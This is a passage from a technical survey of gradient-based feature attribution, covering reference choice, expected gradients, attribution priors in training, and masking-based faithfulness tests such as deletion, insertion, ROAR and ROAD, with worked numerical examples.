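Here CF* is the perfect counterfactual, and C depends on the model's gradients and on the distance between x and CF*. The bound shows that a reference very close to CF* must give nearly the same attributions as CF*. It doesn't guarantee that the closer of two references gives the smaller error, because the actual error can be well below the bound. On synthetic images with a known perfect counterfactual, the attributions did get gradually worse as the reference moved away from it.

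Features that are the same in the scan and its counterfactual get no attribution, even if the model relies on them. For example, an X-ray classifier might report disease only when it sees both a lesion and a particular hospital's label in the corner. The generated healthy image keeps the label and removes the lesion, so its score is neutral and it meets every requirement. The lesion then gets all the attribution and the label gets none. If the classifier relied on the label alone, the problem would show up in the score, because the "healthy" image would still be classified as diseased. A counterfactual that changes only the diseased tissue is therefore a poor choice for finding out whether a model has learned a shortcut.

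Agreement with the marked regions isn't the same as faithfulness to the model. The classifier may use information outside the region that doctors marked, and an accurate attribution should then fall partly outside it too. The team found some sign of this when they took the attributions computed with the zero reference, deleted those outside the marked region, and removed pixels from the image in the order of the remaining attributions. The classifier's confidence did not fall quickly on any of the datasets. This might mean that the classifier uses other parts of the image, or that the altered images were too unnatural for the test to be meaningful. The team could not tell which, and decided not to use such tests to judge faithfulness.

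Part of the improvement comes from the gradients, not just from comparing two similar images. When the team used the plain difference between the scan and the autoencoder's counterfactual as the map, 87% of the map fell outside the marked region in manometry, compared with 72% for integrated gradients. On brain scans the figures were 89% and 61%. The generated images differ from the originals in many small ways that don't affect the classifier, and the gradients give those differences less weight.

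### Can the user's question settle the choice?

Sturmfels and colleagues end their comparison without naming a best reference, and Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. Hentschel and Geiger and colleagues think the right reference follows from what the user wants to know. These positions are compatible, because a specific question can rule out most references even though no reference suits every question.

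Whether a reference is reasonable or a mistake depends on the question being asked about the night photograph. Someone who asks why the model chose "night" over "day" should compare the photograph with the same scene in daylight. Someone who asks why this photograph scores higher than most should compare it with typical photographs. A black image is the right reference only for explaining why the score isn't even higher.

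But a question rarely determines every pixel of the reference. A daylight image could have a clear or a cloudy sky, and Geiger and colleagues' two generators produced different healthy versions of the same scan, with measurably different attributions. Many users also have no definite alternative in mind. If they only ask "Why did the model say this?", the software uses its default reference, which is often all zeros.

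The reference should depend on the question the user wants to answer, because the map that looks best can be wrong. Sturmfels and colleagues illustrate this with images of handwritten digits in which the brightness of the top left corner reveals the digit. A network trained on these images was more than 99% accurate and relied heavily on the corner. An edge detector, which doesn't use the network, produced a map that outlined the digit and looked more convincing than an attribution that correctly highlighted the corner. A user who picks a reference by how its map looks could likewise reject the correct map.

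When no single reference is clearly right, a user can at least compute the attributions with several defensible references and see which features keep their rank. This also helps when the question compares an individual with a group, such as why a patient's predicted risk is higher than that of other patients. No single patient represents all the others, so attributions computed against only one would reflect details irrelevant to the question.

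## Expected gradients: averaging over many references

Expected gradients (EG) averages integrated gradients over a dataset of references. Instead of picking one reference input, the user has to pick the population that the references come from.

### The formula and the algorithm

Erion and colleagues define the attribution for feature i as

EG_i = E[(x_i − x'_i) × ∂f/∂x_i (x' + α(x − x'))]

E is the average over two random quantities, a reference x' drawn from a dataset D and a number α drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Averaging over α replaces the integral in integrated gradients, because the mean of a function along a line equals its expected value at a uniformly random point on that line.

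This form leads directly to an algorithm:

1. Draw a reference x' from the dataset and a number α between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the gradient at the point x' + α(x − x').
3. Multiply each derivative by x_i − x'_i.
4. Repeat this k times and average the results.

Expected gradients needs only one gradient per draw, rather than the full integral for each reference. This works because the estimate from each draw is correct on average, even though a single estimate can be far off.

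Suppose the dataset for the running example, f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1) + x2·x3, holds two references, (0, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1). For the input (2, 1, 3), integrated gradients gives (1, 1.5, 1.5) with the first reference. The second reference differs from the input only in x3, so x3 gets the whole difference in output and the attributions are (0, 0, 2). The average is EG = (0.5, 0.75, 1.75).

Four draws of the algorithm might go as follows.

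| Reference | α | Gradient at the point | Gradient × difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.25 | (1, 0.75, 0.25) | (2, 0.75, 0.75) |
| (2, 1, 1) | 0.6 | (0, 2.2, 1) | (0, 0, 2) |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.8 | (0, 2.4, 0.8) | (0, 2.4, 2.4) |
| (2, 1, 1) | 0.1 | (0, 1.2, 1) | (0, 0, 2) |

Their average is about (0.5, 0.79, 1.79), which is close to the exact answer, although no single row is.

With a fixed budget of gradients, it pays to spread them over many references. Suppose a user can afford 200 gradients in the example and draws the references at random. Using four references with 50 random points each leaves a typical error of about 0.25 in the attribution for x1. Using 200 references with one point each leaves about 0.06. (With only two references one would simply run integrated gradients twice, but real datasets have thousands.)

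### Completeness relative to the average prediction

For each reference, the integrated gradients sum to f(x) − f(x'). Averaging both sides over the references gives

Σ_i EG_i = f(x) − E[f(x')]

In the example, the outputs at the two references are 0 and 2, so the average is 1. The attributions sum to 0.5 + 0.75 + 1.75 = 3, which is 4 − 1.

The starting level is therefore the model's average prediction over the dataset, which is the neutral level Hentschel recommends. If the prediction for an input equals this average, the attributions sum to zero, even if individual attributions are large.

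Averaging the attributions and averaging the references first can give different results. The mean of the two references is (1, 0.5, 0.5), where the output is 1.25. Integrated gradients from that point gives (0, 0.875, 1.875), which sums to 2.75. It assigns nothing to x1, missing its contribution, because the function is already flat at x1 = 1. For linear models, both methods give the same result, w_i times the difference between x_i and the feature's average over the references.

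### What the dataset assumes

Expected gradients treats a missing feature as unknown, with a value that could be any of those in the dataset, whereas integrated gradients gives it one particular value. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* suggests that treating the value as unknown may seem more reasonable, but also asks whether this only postpones the problem, since someone still has to choose the distribution.

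The main benefit of EG for images is that no colour automatically gets zero attribution. Erion and colleagues compared the methods on photographs, using 200 gradients for each. Integrated gradients with a black reference left out black pixels, but EG highlighted them because most of its references are not black in the same places.

EG also assumes that the values of the missing features are independent of the values of the known ones. Each reference is a real row of the dataset, so its own features are consistent with each other, but EG draws it independently of the input. Suppose we use EG to explain a model's prediction for a three-year-old who is 95 cm tall and weighs 14 kg, and the reference is a 40-year-old who is 180 cm tall and weighs 80 kg. The point halfway between them is a 21-year-old who is about 138 cm tall and weighs 47 kg. Few such people exist, so the model may not have learned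 sensible slopes there.

Using photographs as references makes EG sensitive to every colour, but EG then computes nearly every gradient on a blend of the input and another photograph. These blends are stranger images than a black or blurred reference would produce.

One could instead draw references that resemble the input in its known features, but that changes what the attributions mean. A feature that the model never uses could then get a nonzero attribution because it is correlated with one that the model does use. EG always gives an unused feature zero attribution, because the model's derivative with respect to that feature is zero everywhere.

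The references can also be noisy copies of the input. EG then resembles SmoothGrad, since both average gradients over noisy copies. Sturmfels and colleagues think SmoothGrad's maps may look smooth because the noise changes neighbouring pixels independently, so the network can't rely on just one pixel from a correlated group. The two methods still measure different things. For a linear model, SmoothGrad returns the weights, but EG with these references gives every feature an attribution of zero, because the noise that multiplies each derivative averages to zero.

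### Which population to draw from

The choice of reference population can reverse the sign of an attribution. *Do not explain without context* (2021) considers a credit score equal to 5/3 · wages + 2/3 · savings and a customer with wages of 35 and savings of 40. The paper uses Shapley values, which are the same as EG for a linear model. The attribution for wages is 5/3 times the difference between 35 and the population's average wage. Compared with all customers, this customer's wages raise the score and the savings lower it. Compared only with customers who paid off their loans, wages have the most negative effect, because those customers earn more on average.

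Both attributions are correct. The first explains why the customer scores above or below the typical customer. The paper argues that the second is better for someone who wants to know how to get credit, since it shows where the customer falls short of people who repaid. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) likewise argues that the question should determine the references, and uses counterfactuals of the input as the reference dataset.

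How the user picks rows from a given population may matter less. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) compares four sets of references for a model of Californian house prices, again with Shapley values. Random rows, the full training set and k-means cluster centres gave very similar attributions. The fourth set, counterfactuals with the lowest price in the data, gave quite different attributions, with most features raising the price.

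That similarity isn't guaranteed. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that random rows estimate the attributions for the training data, while cluster centres define a different distribution with its own correct attributions. If the two sets of attributions differ, more computation won't necessarily make them agree.

Specialists may already have a natural population from which to draw references. *FRInGe* (2026) cites work in particle physics that drew them from background events, the ordinary collisions that physicists try to tell apart from a signal. Such references could give more meaningful attributions than a reference of zeros.

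A population of references is sometimes the wrong choice. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) deals with banks that need to explain why a forecast changed between two runs. The natural reference is the input to the first run. With that as the only reference, EG just estimates integrated gradients by random sampling. A broader set could represent uncertainty about the first run, but the attributions would then explain the difference from an average forecast instead of the change the bank was asked about.

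### Contributions that cancel

A feature can get an attribution of zero because it raises the output relative to some references and lowers it relative to others. Suppose a model's predicted risk rises by 0.01 for each year of age, and half of the reference patients are 30 and half are 70. For a 50-year-old, age contributes 0.2 relative to the younger patients and −0.2 relative to the older ones. These average to an attribution of 0, even if age is the only feature the model uses.

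The zero attribution is reasonable because EG explains how a prediction differs from the average prediction, and being of average age doesn't explain that difference. But it isn't evidence that the model ignores age. Integrated gradients gives a feature zero attribution when it equals its reference value, even if the model uses that feature. In a linear model, EG does the same when the feature equals its average.

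*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) treats averaging over references and separating positive from negative effects as two distinct ways to improve an attribution method. Averaging makes it less likely that one reference dominates the result, but positive and negative contributions can still cancel. A user of EG can keep them separate by averaging each feature's positive and negative contributions separately. For the 50-year-old, these averages are 0.1 and −0.1, which add up to the attribution of 0 but show that age affects the prediction.

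### GradientSHAP and Shapley values

Software often offers EG under the name GradientSHAP, after SHAP, which is also a software library. SHAP's documentation describes its GradientExplainer as an implementation of expected gradients, which adapts integrated gradients to approximate Shapley values.

Shapley values can use a dataset of references in the same way. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) proves that one can compute them for each reference separately and average the results. The proof assumes, as described above, that missing features take values from the dataset regardless of the known features' values. An earlier version of DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values for neural networks, used the mean input as a single reference.

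EG can differ from Shapley values even when both use the same references. They agree in the running example because both split a product of two features in the same way. But they divide the credit differently in the earlier glove example, and averaging over more references doesn't generally remove such differences. According to Captum's documentation, its GradientShap approximates Shapley values if the features are independent and the explanation is additive. A user who needs Shapley values should not rely on those conditions alone, because the two methods disagree on the gloves even when there is only one reference and so no correlation between features.

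The two libraries also differ in their default number of draws, which is 200 in SHAP and 5 in Captum. Captum can add Gaussian noise to the input before each draw, which averages the attribution over noisy copies of the input, but the noise is off by default. It can also leave out the factor x_i − x'_i, in which case the attributions are average slopes and do not add up to a difference in output.

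Five draws are very few. In the running example, a draw contributes to x1's attribution only if it picks the reference (0, 0, 0) and a point in the first half of the line, which happens a quarter of the time. With five draws, x1 has a 24% chance of getting an attribution of exactly zero.

### How many draws are enough

Erion and colleagues tested how many draws expected gradients needs to converge, using a synthetic dataset of 1,000 rows and 60 features, some of them in highly correlated groups of three. They computed attributions with all 1,000 rows as references, then measured the average absolute difference between these and the attributions from fewer draws. The attributions were stable by 100 to 200 draws, so the team used 200 in its benchmarks.

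A model with thousands of pixels or a more varied population could need more draws. Sturmfels and colleagues used 500 draws for photographs and found that EG converged more slowly than integrated gradients with the same number of gradients, as expected, because EG averages over the references as well as the line. The typical error of a random average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of draws, so halving the error takes four times as many. Kamalov and colleagues note that evenly spaced points on a single line do better for smooth models, because doubling the number of points halves the error.

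Many of EG's guarantees hold only after convergence. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, show that with one draw, EG satisfies only one of the six axioms, the one requiring zero attribution for features the model never uses. Some of these failures are easy to fix. Two networks with identical outputs can get different attributions because the random draws differ, but using the same draws for both makes the attributions equal. Completeness has no similar fix, because it depends on the gradients along the whole line from the reference to the input, and one draw gives the gradient at only one point.

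As with integrated gradients, the individual attributions can be inaccurate even when their sum is close to its target. Repeating the calculation with a new random seed is a simple further check. If the ranking of the features changes, there were too few draws.

### Penalising attributions during training

When Erion and colleagues use EG to penalise a model during training, the model minimises

error + λ · Ω(attributions)

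where Ω is the penalty and λ sets its strength. They call the penalty an attribution prior, because it expresses a prior belief about how the model should behave.

Integrated gradients is slow for this purpose because every example needs dozens of gradients at every step. Erion and colleagues cite a study in which it made training up to 30 times slower. With EG, one draw per example can be enough because the errors of individual steps tend to average out over many steps, as they do when networks learn from small batches of data. The other examples in the batch can serve as the references, so the computer doesn't need to load more data.

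The errors don't average out completely, though, because many penalties use absolute values. If a feature's one-draw attributions alternate between 1 and −1, their average is 0 but their average absolute value is 1, so such a penalty also increases with noise in the estimate.

The team tried three kinds of penalty, with a different number of draws for each.

In the image experiment, which used one draw, the penalty was the sum of the absolute differences between the attributions of neighbouring pixels, which encourages smooth maps. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the penalised network was more than twice as accurate as the ordinary one on very noisy test images. On clean images, its accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.85. The team had chosen the λ that gave the smoothest maps while keeping accuracy within 10% of the original. When they allowed a loss of only about 1%, accuracy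 on clean images was 0.925, but the gain in robustness was small. Penalising the vanilla gradient also gave a modest gain.

The task was to predict from gene expression how leukaemia cells from 218 patients would respond to 145 drugs. The penalty encouraged the model to give attributions of similar size to genes that interact in the body. This improved predictions significantly over ten training runs (p = 0.002). Replacing the real gene network with a random one gave no significant improvement, so the biological information seems to have been responsible. Applying the same penalty to the vanilla gradient didn't improve predictions significantly either.

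**Mortality, 100 draws.** The team predicted ten-year survival from medical records, training on only 100 patients at a time and repeating the experiment 200 times. The penalty was smaller for models that concentrated their attributions on a few features, as measured by the Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality. The resulting models were more accurate and used fewer features than those trained with the other penalties in the main comparison, including the same penalty on the vanilla gradient. Penalising the total size of the EG attributions instead did significantly worse, so the form of the penalty mattered as well as the attribution method.

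These experiments show that EG can be useful in training. They are weaker evidence that it explains a finished model correctly, since a penalty can improve predictions even if the attributions are inaccurate.

### A cheaper alternative for some networks

Hesse and colleagues avoid sampling by changing the network. They remove the bias terms from networks with ReLU or similar activations, which makes the gradient the same at every point on the line from zero to the input. Integrated gradients with a zero reference therefore equals gradient × input, which requires computing only one gradient. They call this attribution X-Gradient.

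Removing the biases reduced accuracy only slightly. On ImageNet, the share of photographs whose correct class was among the network's top five guesses fell from 90.4% to 90.3% for VGG16 and from 92.6% to 91.1% for ResNet-50.

The team then repeated the mortality experiment. EG needed about 32 references to match X-Gradient, and did slightly better with more. To show how much computation this would take for a large network, they timed the training of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Each iteration took 1.12 seconds using EG with 32 references and 0.0086 seconds with X-Gradient, so EG took about 130 times as long. EG also used about three and a half times as much memory.

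The ratio of 130 probably overstates the usual difference for images. The 32 references come from an experiment with a small network trained on medical records, while Erion and colleagues used one reference in their image experiments. The timing also used batches of only two images. With one reference, EG and X-Gradient both need one gradient per example, but Hesse and colleagues found that EG was less effective in the mortality experiment with this setting.

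X-Gradient also returns to the zero reference, which means that features whose value is zero always get zero attribution. It doesn't apply to an existing network that has biases, so it mainly suits people who are about to train a model and plan to compute many attributions.

### Weighting the references or drawing them along the path

EG gives every reference it draws the same weight. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Weighted Integrated Gradients for Feature Attribution*, argue that some references suit a given input better than others. They compute integrated gradients for each reference, mask the highest-ranked pixels, and count how many they must mask to halve the model's output. They then weight each reference in inverse proportion to that count.

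The attributions then sum to f(x) minus the weighted average of the outputs at the references. If the reference (0, 0, 0) in the running example had a weight of 3/4 and (2, 1, 1) had 1/4, the attributions would be (0.75, 1.125, 1.625). They sum to 3.5, because the weighted average output is 0.5. The weights are different for each input, so two patients' attributions may be relative to different average outputs, which makes them harder to compare. The weights also depend on the model, so the method no longer satisfies the linearity axiom.

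Tran and colleagues compared the method with EG on six image networks, using 5 to 10 references per image. On the deletion test, where lower is better, the score for ResNet-50 fell from 0.045 to 0.029, and the other networks improved by at least 24%. Some of this improvement is to be expected, because the method chooses its weights using a masking test, and the deletion test is also a masking test. The share of high-ranking pixels that lie within the object's outline is better evidence, since the weights don't use the outline. That share rose for all six networks, including from 0.390 to 0.447 for ResNet-50.

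They also report that dropping the worst references saves 40–50% of the computation. However, their algorithm has to compute a reference's attributions before it can score the reference, so most of the work for that reference is done before it can be dropped. Their proof that weighting reduces variance assumes that the weights are inversely proportional to the variance of each reference's attributions, which the masking count doesn't ensure.

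For language models, *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) instead uses a counterfactual version of each prompt as the reference for that prompt. It runs one backward pass per example.

The path-sampled integrated gradients of Kamalov and colleagues is a special case of EG in which the references lie on the straight line between a starting reference and the input. A reference at position s on the line contributes only the gradients between s and the input, so a gradient at position α counts once for every reference before it. With evenly spread references, its weight is α. The method therefore reduces to a single weighted integral and needs no random draws.

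The attributions sum to the output at the input minus the average output along the line from the reference to the input. In the running example, the average output between (0, 0, 0) and the input is 1.75, and the attributions (0.25, 1, 1) sum to 2.25. The method takes no more compute than integrated gradients, but the user still has to choose a starting reference, and features whose values match that reference still get zero attribution.

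## How masking tests score an attribution

A masking test removes features from the input and runs the model again. If an attribution ranks the features well, removing the top-ranked ones should change the output more than removing others. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) proposed such a test for image heatmaps, and *RISE* (2018) introduced the two versions that most papers now use, deletion and insertion.

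### Deletion and insertion

The deletion test has five steps:

1. Rank the features from the highest attribution to the lowest.
2. Put the replacement value in place of the top feature, or the top group of features.
3. Run the model on the altered input and record the output.
4. Replace the next group as well, and continue down the ranking.
5. Average the recorded outputs, which gives the area under the curve of output against features removed.

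With L steps, the score is

Deletion = (1/L) · Σ_k f(x with the top k groups replaced)

A low deletion score is good because it means the output fell early. Insertion starts with every feature at its replacement value and restores the original values, most important first, so a high score is good.

Restoring the top k features gives the same input as deleting all the others. Insertion therefore amounts to deleting the least important features first, as Gevaert and colleagues point out, rather than to running deletion backwards. The 2015 paper ran deletion in both orders and used the gap between the two curves as its score.

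The details of masking tests vary between papers. Gevaert and colleagues stop deletion after replacing 15% of the pixels, and also use a variant that replaces whole segments of the image. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) removes 5% of a text's tokens at each step and records the probability that the predicted class flips, so a high deletion score is good in that test. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) notes that the replacement value, the masking operation and the step size together determine which inputs the test evaluates. Scores from two papers are comparable only if all of these details match.

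### The running example

The running example is f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1) + x2·x3 at the input (2, 1, 3), and deleting a feature sets it to zero. The vanilla gradient gives (0, 3, 1), integrated gradients gives (1, 1.5, 1.5), and expected gradients with the two references used earlier gives (0.5, 0.75, 1.75). All three rank x1 last. Deleting either x2 or x3 makes the product zero and leaves an output of 1. Deleting the other then changes nothing, and deleting x1 after that brings the output to 0.

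| Order | Deletion outputs | Total (lower is better) | Insertion outputs | Total (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x2, x3, x1 (all three methods) | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 0, 3, 4 | 7 |
| x2, x1, x3 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 1, 4 | 5 |
| x1, x2, x3 | 3, 0, 0 | 3 | 1, 1, 4 | 6 |
| Average over all six orders | | 2 | | 6 |

Swapping x2 and x3 in any row leaves the numbers unchanged, so the table covers every order.

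The three methods get the same score although their attributions differ, because deletion uses only the ranking of the features. An attribution of (−5, 1000, 2) would also score 2.

On deletion, the three methods' order scores no better than a random order does on average. Once x2 is gone, x3 no longer matters and x1 is the best feature to remove next, but the test can't adapt because the ranking is fixed in advance. The order with the best deletion score puts x3 last, even though removing x3 alone lowers the output as much as removing x2 alone. That order also has the worst insertion score. The three methods' order has the best possible insertion score, because x2 and x3 need to be restored together. The three methods' order also has the largest gap between the two deletion curves. Interactions between features can therefore give the same ranking a mediocre score or the best possible one,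 depending on whether the test removes features or restores them.

### Keep and remove tests

Erion and colleagues used 18 related tests from the SHAP software. Each test combines three choices:

- *Keep or remove.* A keep test masks the features that should matter least and leaves the important ones for last. A remove test masks the important ones first.
- *Positive, negative or absolute.* Positive tests look for the features that raise the output most, and negative tests for those that lower it most. Absolute tests ignore the sign and measure the model's accuracy instead of its output.
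- *Mean, resample or impute.* The replacement value is the feature's average, a value drawn from the data, or an estimate based on the features that remain.

The "keep positive" test with mean masking, for example, replaces features with their mean values, from the lowest attribution to the highest. If the signs are right, the features that were lowering the output are masked first, so the output rises before it falls. The score is the area under the curve of the output as features are masked. The software defines all 18 scores so that higher is better.

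### Tests that use the values

Some tests check the sizes of the attributions as well as their order. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, define a property called sensitivity-n. An attribution a has it if, for every set S of n features,

Σ_{i in S} a_i = f(x) − f(x with the features in S set to zero)

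When n is the total number of features, this is completeness with a zero reference. They prove that integrated gradients and the other methods they study satisfy the property for every n only if the model behaves linearly. In the running example, removing x2, removing x3, and removing both each lower the output by 3, so no pair of attributions to x2 and x3 can match all three changes.

So in practice, the test measures how closely the two sides of the equation agree. Ancona and colleagues draw 100 random sets of n features, compute the correlation between the summed attributions and the changes in output, and repeat this for different values of n. The running example has few enough sets that we can use them all.

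| Features removed | Vanilla gradient | Integrated gradients | Expected gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Two | −0.76 | −1.00 | −0.65 |

A sensitivity-n score is hard to interpret without knowing n. Here, integrated gradients gets a perfect score for single features (n = 1) but the worst possible score for pairs (n = 2). It gives x2 and x3 the largest combined attribution of any pair, but removing them lowers the output by only 3, while removing x1 and either x2 or x3 lowers it by 4.

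*Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) defines faithfulness correlation, which is nearly the same test. It also fixes the size of the sets, but lets the user choose the replacement value. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (Covert, Kim and Lee, 2022) uses the name for a version that pools sets of all sizes. Pooling can raise the score of a poor attribution, because larger sets tend to have both larger sums and larger effects. Across all seven non-empty sets in the running example, the correlation is 0.71 for integrated gradients and 0.56 for the vanilla gradient. It is 0.68 for an attribution of (1, 1, 1), which doesn't distinguish the features at all. With sets of one size, this attribution's sums would all be equal and the correlation would be undefined, because both quantities have to vary, as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria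 for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) specifies.

Correlations also ignore overall scale, so doubling every attribution doesn't change the score. Another test, infidelity, measures the average squared difference between the predicted and actual changes in the model's output, after multiplying all the attributions by the single factor that fits best. It can use any change to the input, not just removing features.

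### What replaces a removed feature

Every masking test needs a way to remove features, and each of the usual ways has a drawback.

| Replacement | Drawback |
|---|---|
| A constant, such as black or the mean | Features already near that value barely change |
| Random noise | It adds fine patterns that real images lack |
| A blurred copy | Much of the information may survive |
| Values sampled from other inputs | They may clash with the features around them |
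| Inpainting, where a generative model fills the gap | The model may put the evidence back |
| Hiding the token, in a transformer | The network may never have seen an incomplete input |

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the inpainting problem with a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. Deletion removes the snow first, and the generative model fills the hole with more snow. When the test gets to the dog, the generative model may replace it with snow too. The output then stays high, so a correct attribution gets a bad score.

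They compared 11 replacement values by how much information each removed and how strange it made the image. They measured the information removed by how far the network's logits fell, and strangeness by the altered image's distance from the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. The values that removed more information also produced stranger images. For most of the values, the network still confidently predicted some class even after they replaced the whole image. Their own alternative, an image optimised to make the inputs to the network's last layer zero, gives a better trade-off, but each network needs its own image. The ranking of attribution methods on deletion also changed with the replacement value.

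A vision transformer allows part of an image to be removed without a replacement colour. The model cuts the image into patches, typically 196, and turns each one into a token. Its attention layers then combine information across tokens. Covert and colleagues hide a patch by setting its attention scores to a large negative number before the softmax, so the other tokens give it practically no weight.

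### The out-of-distribution objection

The main objection to masking tests is that the output may fall only because the altered input disrupts the model. Masked inputs are out-of-distribution, since models rarely train on photographs with thousands of grey pixels.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 network fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53% accuracy, so most of the information was still in the images, but the original network could not use it.

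Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022), in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, remark that image networks usually still work on masked inputs. Covert and colleagues found that vision transformers' predictions changed little when fewer than 25% of the patches were missing, but diverged increasingly from the originals beyond that. This finding supports stopping deletion early, as Gevaert and colleagues do.

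Insertion can't avoid the problem the same way, because it starts with only replacement values. Picard and colleagues found that strongly out-of-distribution images contributed about 80% of the insertion score but about 20% of the deletion score.

### Retraining, and the leak through the mask

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". They compute attributions for every training and test image, replace the top-ranked share of pixels in each image with the average colour, and train a new network from scratch on the modified images. The lower the new network's test accuracy, the better the attribution. They repeat this for several shares between 10% and 90%, with five training runs each, so the test takes a lot of computation.

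They also tested it on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. A deliberately wrong ranking put the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, removing these features quickly reduced accuracy, so the wrong ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until all 12 were gone.

But the ranking was wrong about the data, not necessarily about the model. All 16 features shared a common noise term, so the original linear model probably depended on the uninformative features, which it could use to subtract that noise. More generally, Gevaert and colleagues argue that a retrained network can use different parts of the input, so ROAR measures which features are informative in the data. They leave it out of their benchmark for that reason. ROAR can also miss an important feature if another one carries the same information, because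 accuracy may not fall until both are removed.

Retraining also creates a problem called mask leakage, in which the shape of the removed region can reveal the class. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right. Removing the pixels that a good attribution ranks highest removes the object and leaves a hole on the same side. The retrained network can infer the side from the hole, so its accuracy stays high and the good attribution gets a bad score.

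They write the leak as an identity. If C is the class, M the mask and x′ the masked image, the information about the class in the masked image is

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask's shape. The third cancels the second if the mask is hard to recognise in the image. But if every removed pixel has the same colour, a network can reconstruct the mask almost perfectly, so the third term vanishes and the score includes all the information leaked by the mask's shape.

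One experiment tested how much a mask can reveal by training a network on the masks alone, without pixel values. On CIFAR-10, the network reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from a smoothed version of integrated gradients, compared with 85% for full images.

To make the mask hard to see, they set each removed pixel to a weighted average of its neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for the four diagonal ones, and add a little noise. If neighbouring pixels are also missing, they solve for all the missing pixels together. When a constant colour filled the removed pixels, removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first gave unrelated rankings of eight attribution methods (correlation −0.01). The new replacement raised the correlation to 0.61. It also made rankings with and without retraining similar, with correlations of 0.84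 and 0.94 for the two removal orders, so they dropped the retraining. The resulting test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), took 33 seconds per attribution method instead of 65 minutes. Kim and colleagues added ROAD to their tests of Spectral IG because of the leak in ordinary insertion and deletion.

Leakage can also occur without retraining. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) found that, for classes with distinctive shapes, such as sunglasses, blacking out or greying out the object in a photograph reduced accuracy much less than a method designed to hide the mask's shape. Gupta and colleagues searched for masks that would support a wrong label. The model assigned "frog" a probability of at most 0.00001 for one photograph of a bird. With the mask they found, the average probability of "frog" during insertion was about 0.71, although every visible pixel came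 from the bird photograph. They conclude that a method should both achieve a high insertion score for the right label and fail to produce convincing masks for wrong labels.

### Fine-tuning the model on masked inputs

The main answer to the out-of-distribution objection is now to teach the model to handle missing features before testing. Covert and colleagues start with a copy g of the trained model f. For each training image, they choose how many patches to keep, pick those patches at random, and adjust g so that its prediction from the visible patches S is close to f's prediction from the whole image. The loss is

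average of KL( f(x) ‖ g(x_S) )

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The best possible g outputs the average of f(x) over all images that share the visible patches. Removing a patch then means not knowing what it contained.

In the experiments, the predictions of fine-tuned models stayed closest to the full-image predictions, no matter how many patches were missing. After fine-tuning, hiding the patches worked about as well as setting them to zero, so fine-tuning mattered more than how the patches were removed.

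One fine-tuned model can test every attribution method at every number of removed patches, whereas ROAR needs new networks for each combination. Fine-tuning uses random masks, so the model can't learn anything about the class from their shapes. Covert and colleagues' own attribution method did best with the fine-tuned model, but several others beat it after ROAR-style retraining on each method's masks. When they retrained without positional embeddings, the part of a transformer's input that records where each patch lies, their method again caused the fastest fall in accuracy for small numbers of removed patches. This suggests that the locations of the removed patches had revealed the class.

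Fine-tuning doesn't entirely remove the gap between the data and the model. Suppose f uses only x1, and x2 is always equal to x1. If the test removes x1, g can recover it from x2, so the output doesn't change even though f depends on x1. Setting only x1 to zero in f would reveal the dependence, but that input never occurs in the data.

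## What masking tests have found about the three methods

Published masking tests rank the three methods inconsistently. Expected gradients (EG) and integrated gradients (IG) usually get similar scores. The vanilla gradient has scored close to random in some tests and beaten IG in others, sometimes within the same study.

### Signed and unsigned tests on synthetic data

Erion and colleagues ran their 18 keep and remove tests on two synthetic datasets with 60 features each. In one, the features are independent and the label is a linear function of them. The other is nearly the same, except that some features form groups of three with a correlation of 0.99. The table gives the scores with mean masking; higher is better.

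| Test | Features | EG | IG | Vanilla gradient | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep positive | Independent | 4.096 | 4.055 | 0.044 | −0.152 |
| Keep positive | Correlated | 3.731 | 3.667 | 0.096 | 0.033 |
| Keep absolute | Independent | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.902 | 0.470 |
| Keep absolute | Correlated | 0.906 | 0.905 | 0.838 | 0.593 |
| Remove absolute | Correlated | 0.897 | 0.872 | 0.729 | 0.400 |

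The vanilla gradient did about as badly as a random ranking on the 24 signed tests across the two datasets. It never scored above 0.18, while expected gradients and integrated gradients scored between 3.3 and 4.4. In a linear model, a feature's derivative has the same sign whether the feature's value is above or below average, so the derivative can't show whether the feature raised or lowered a particular output.

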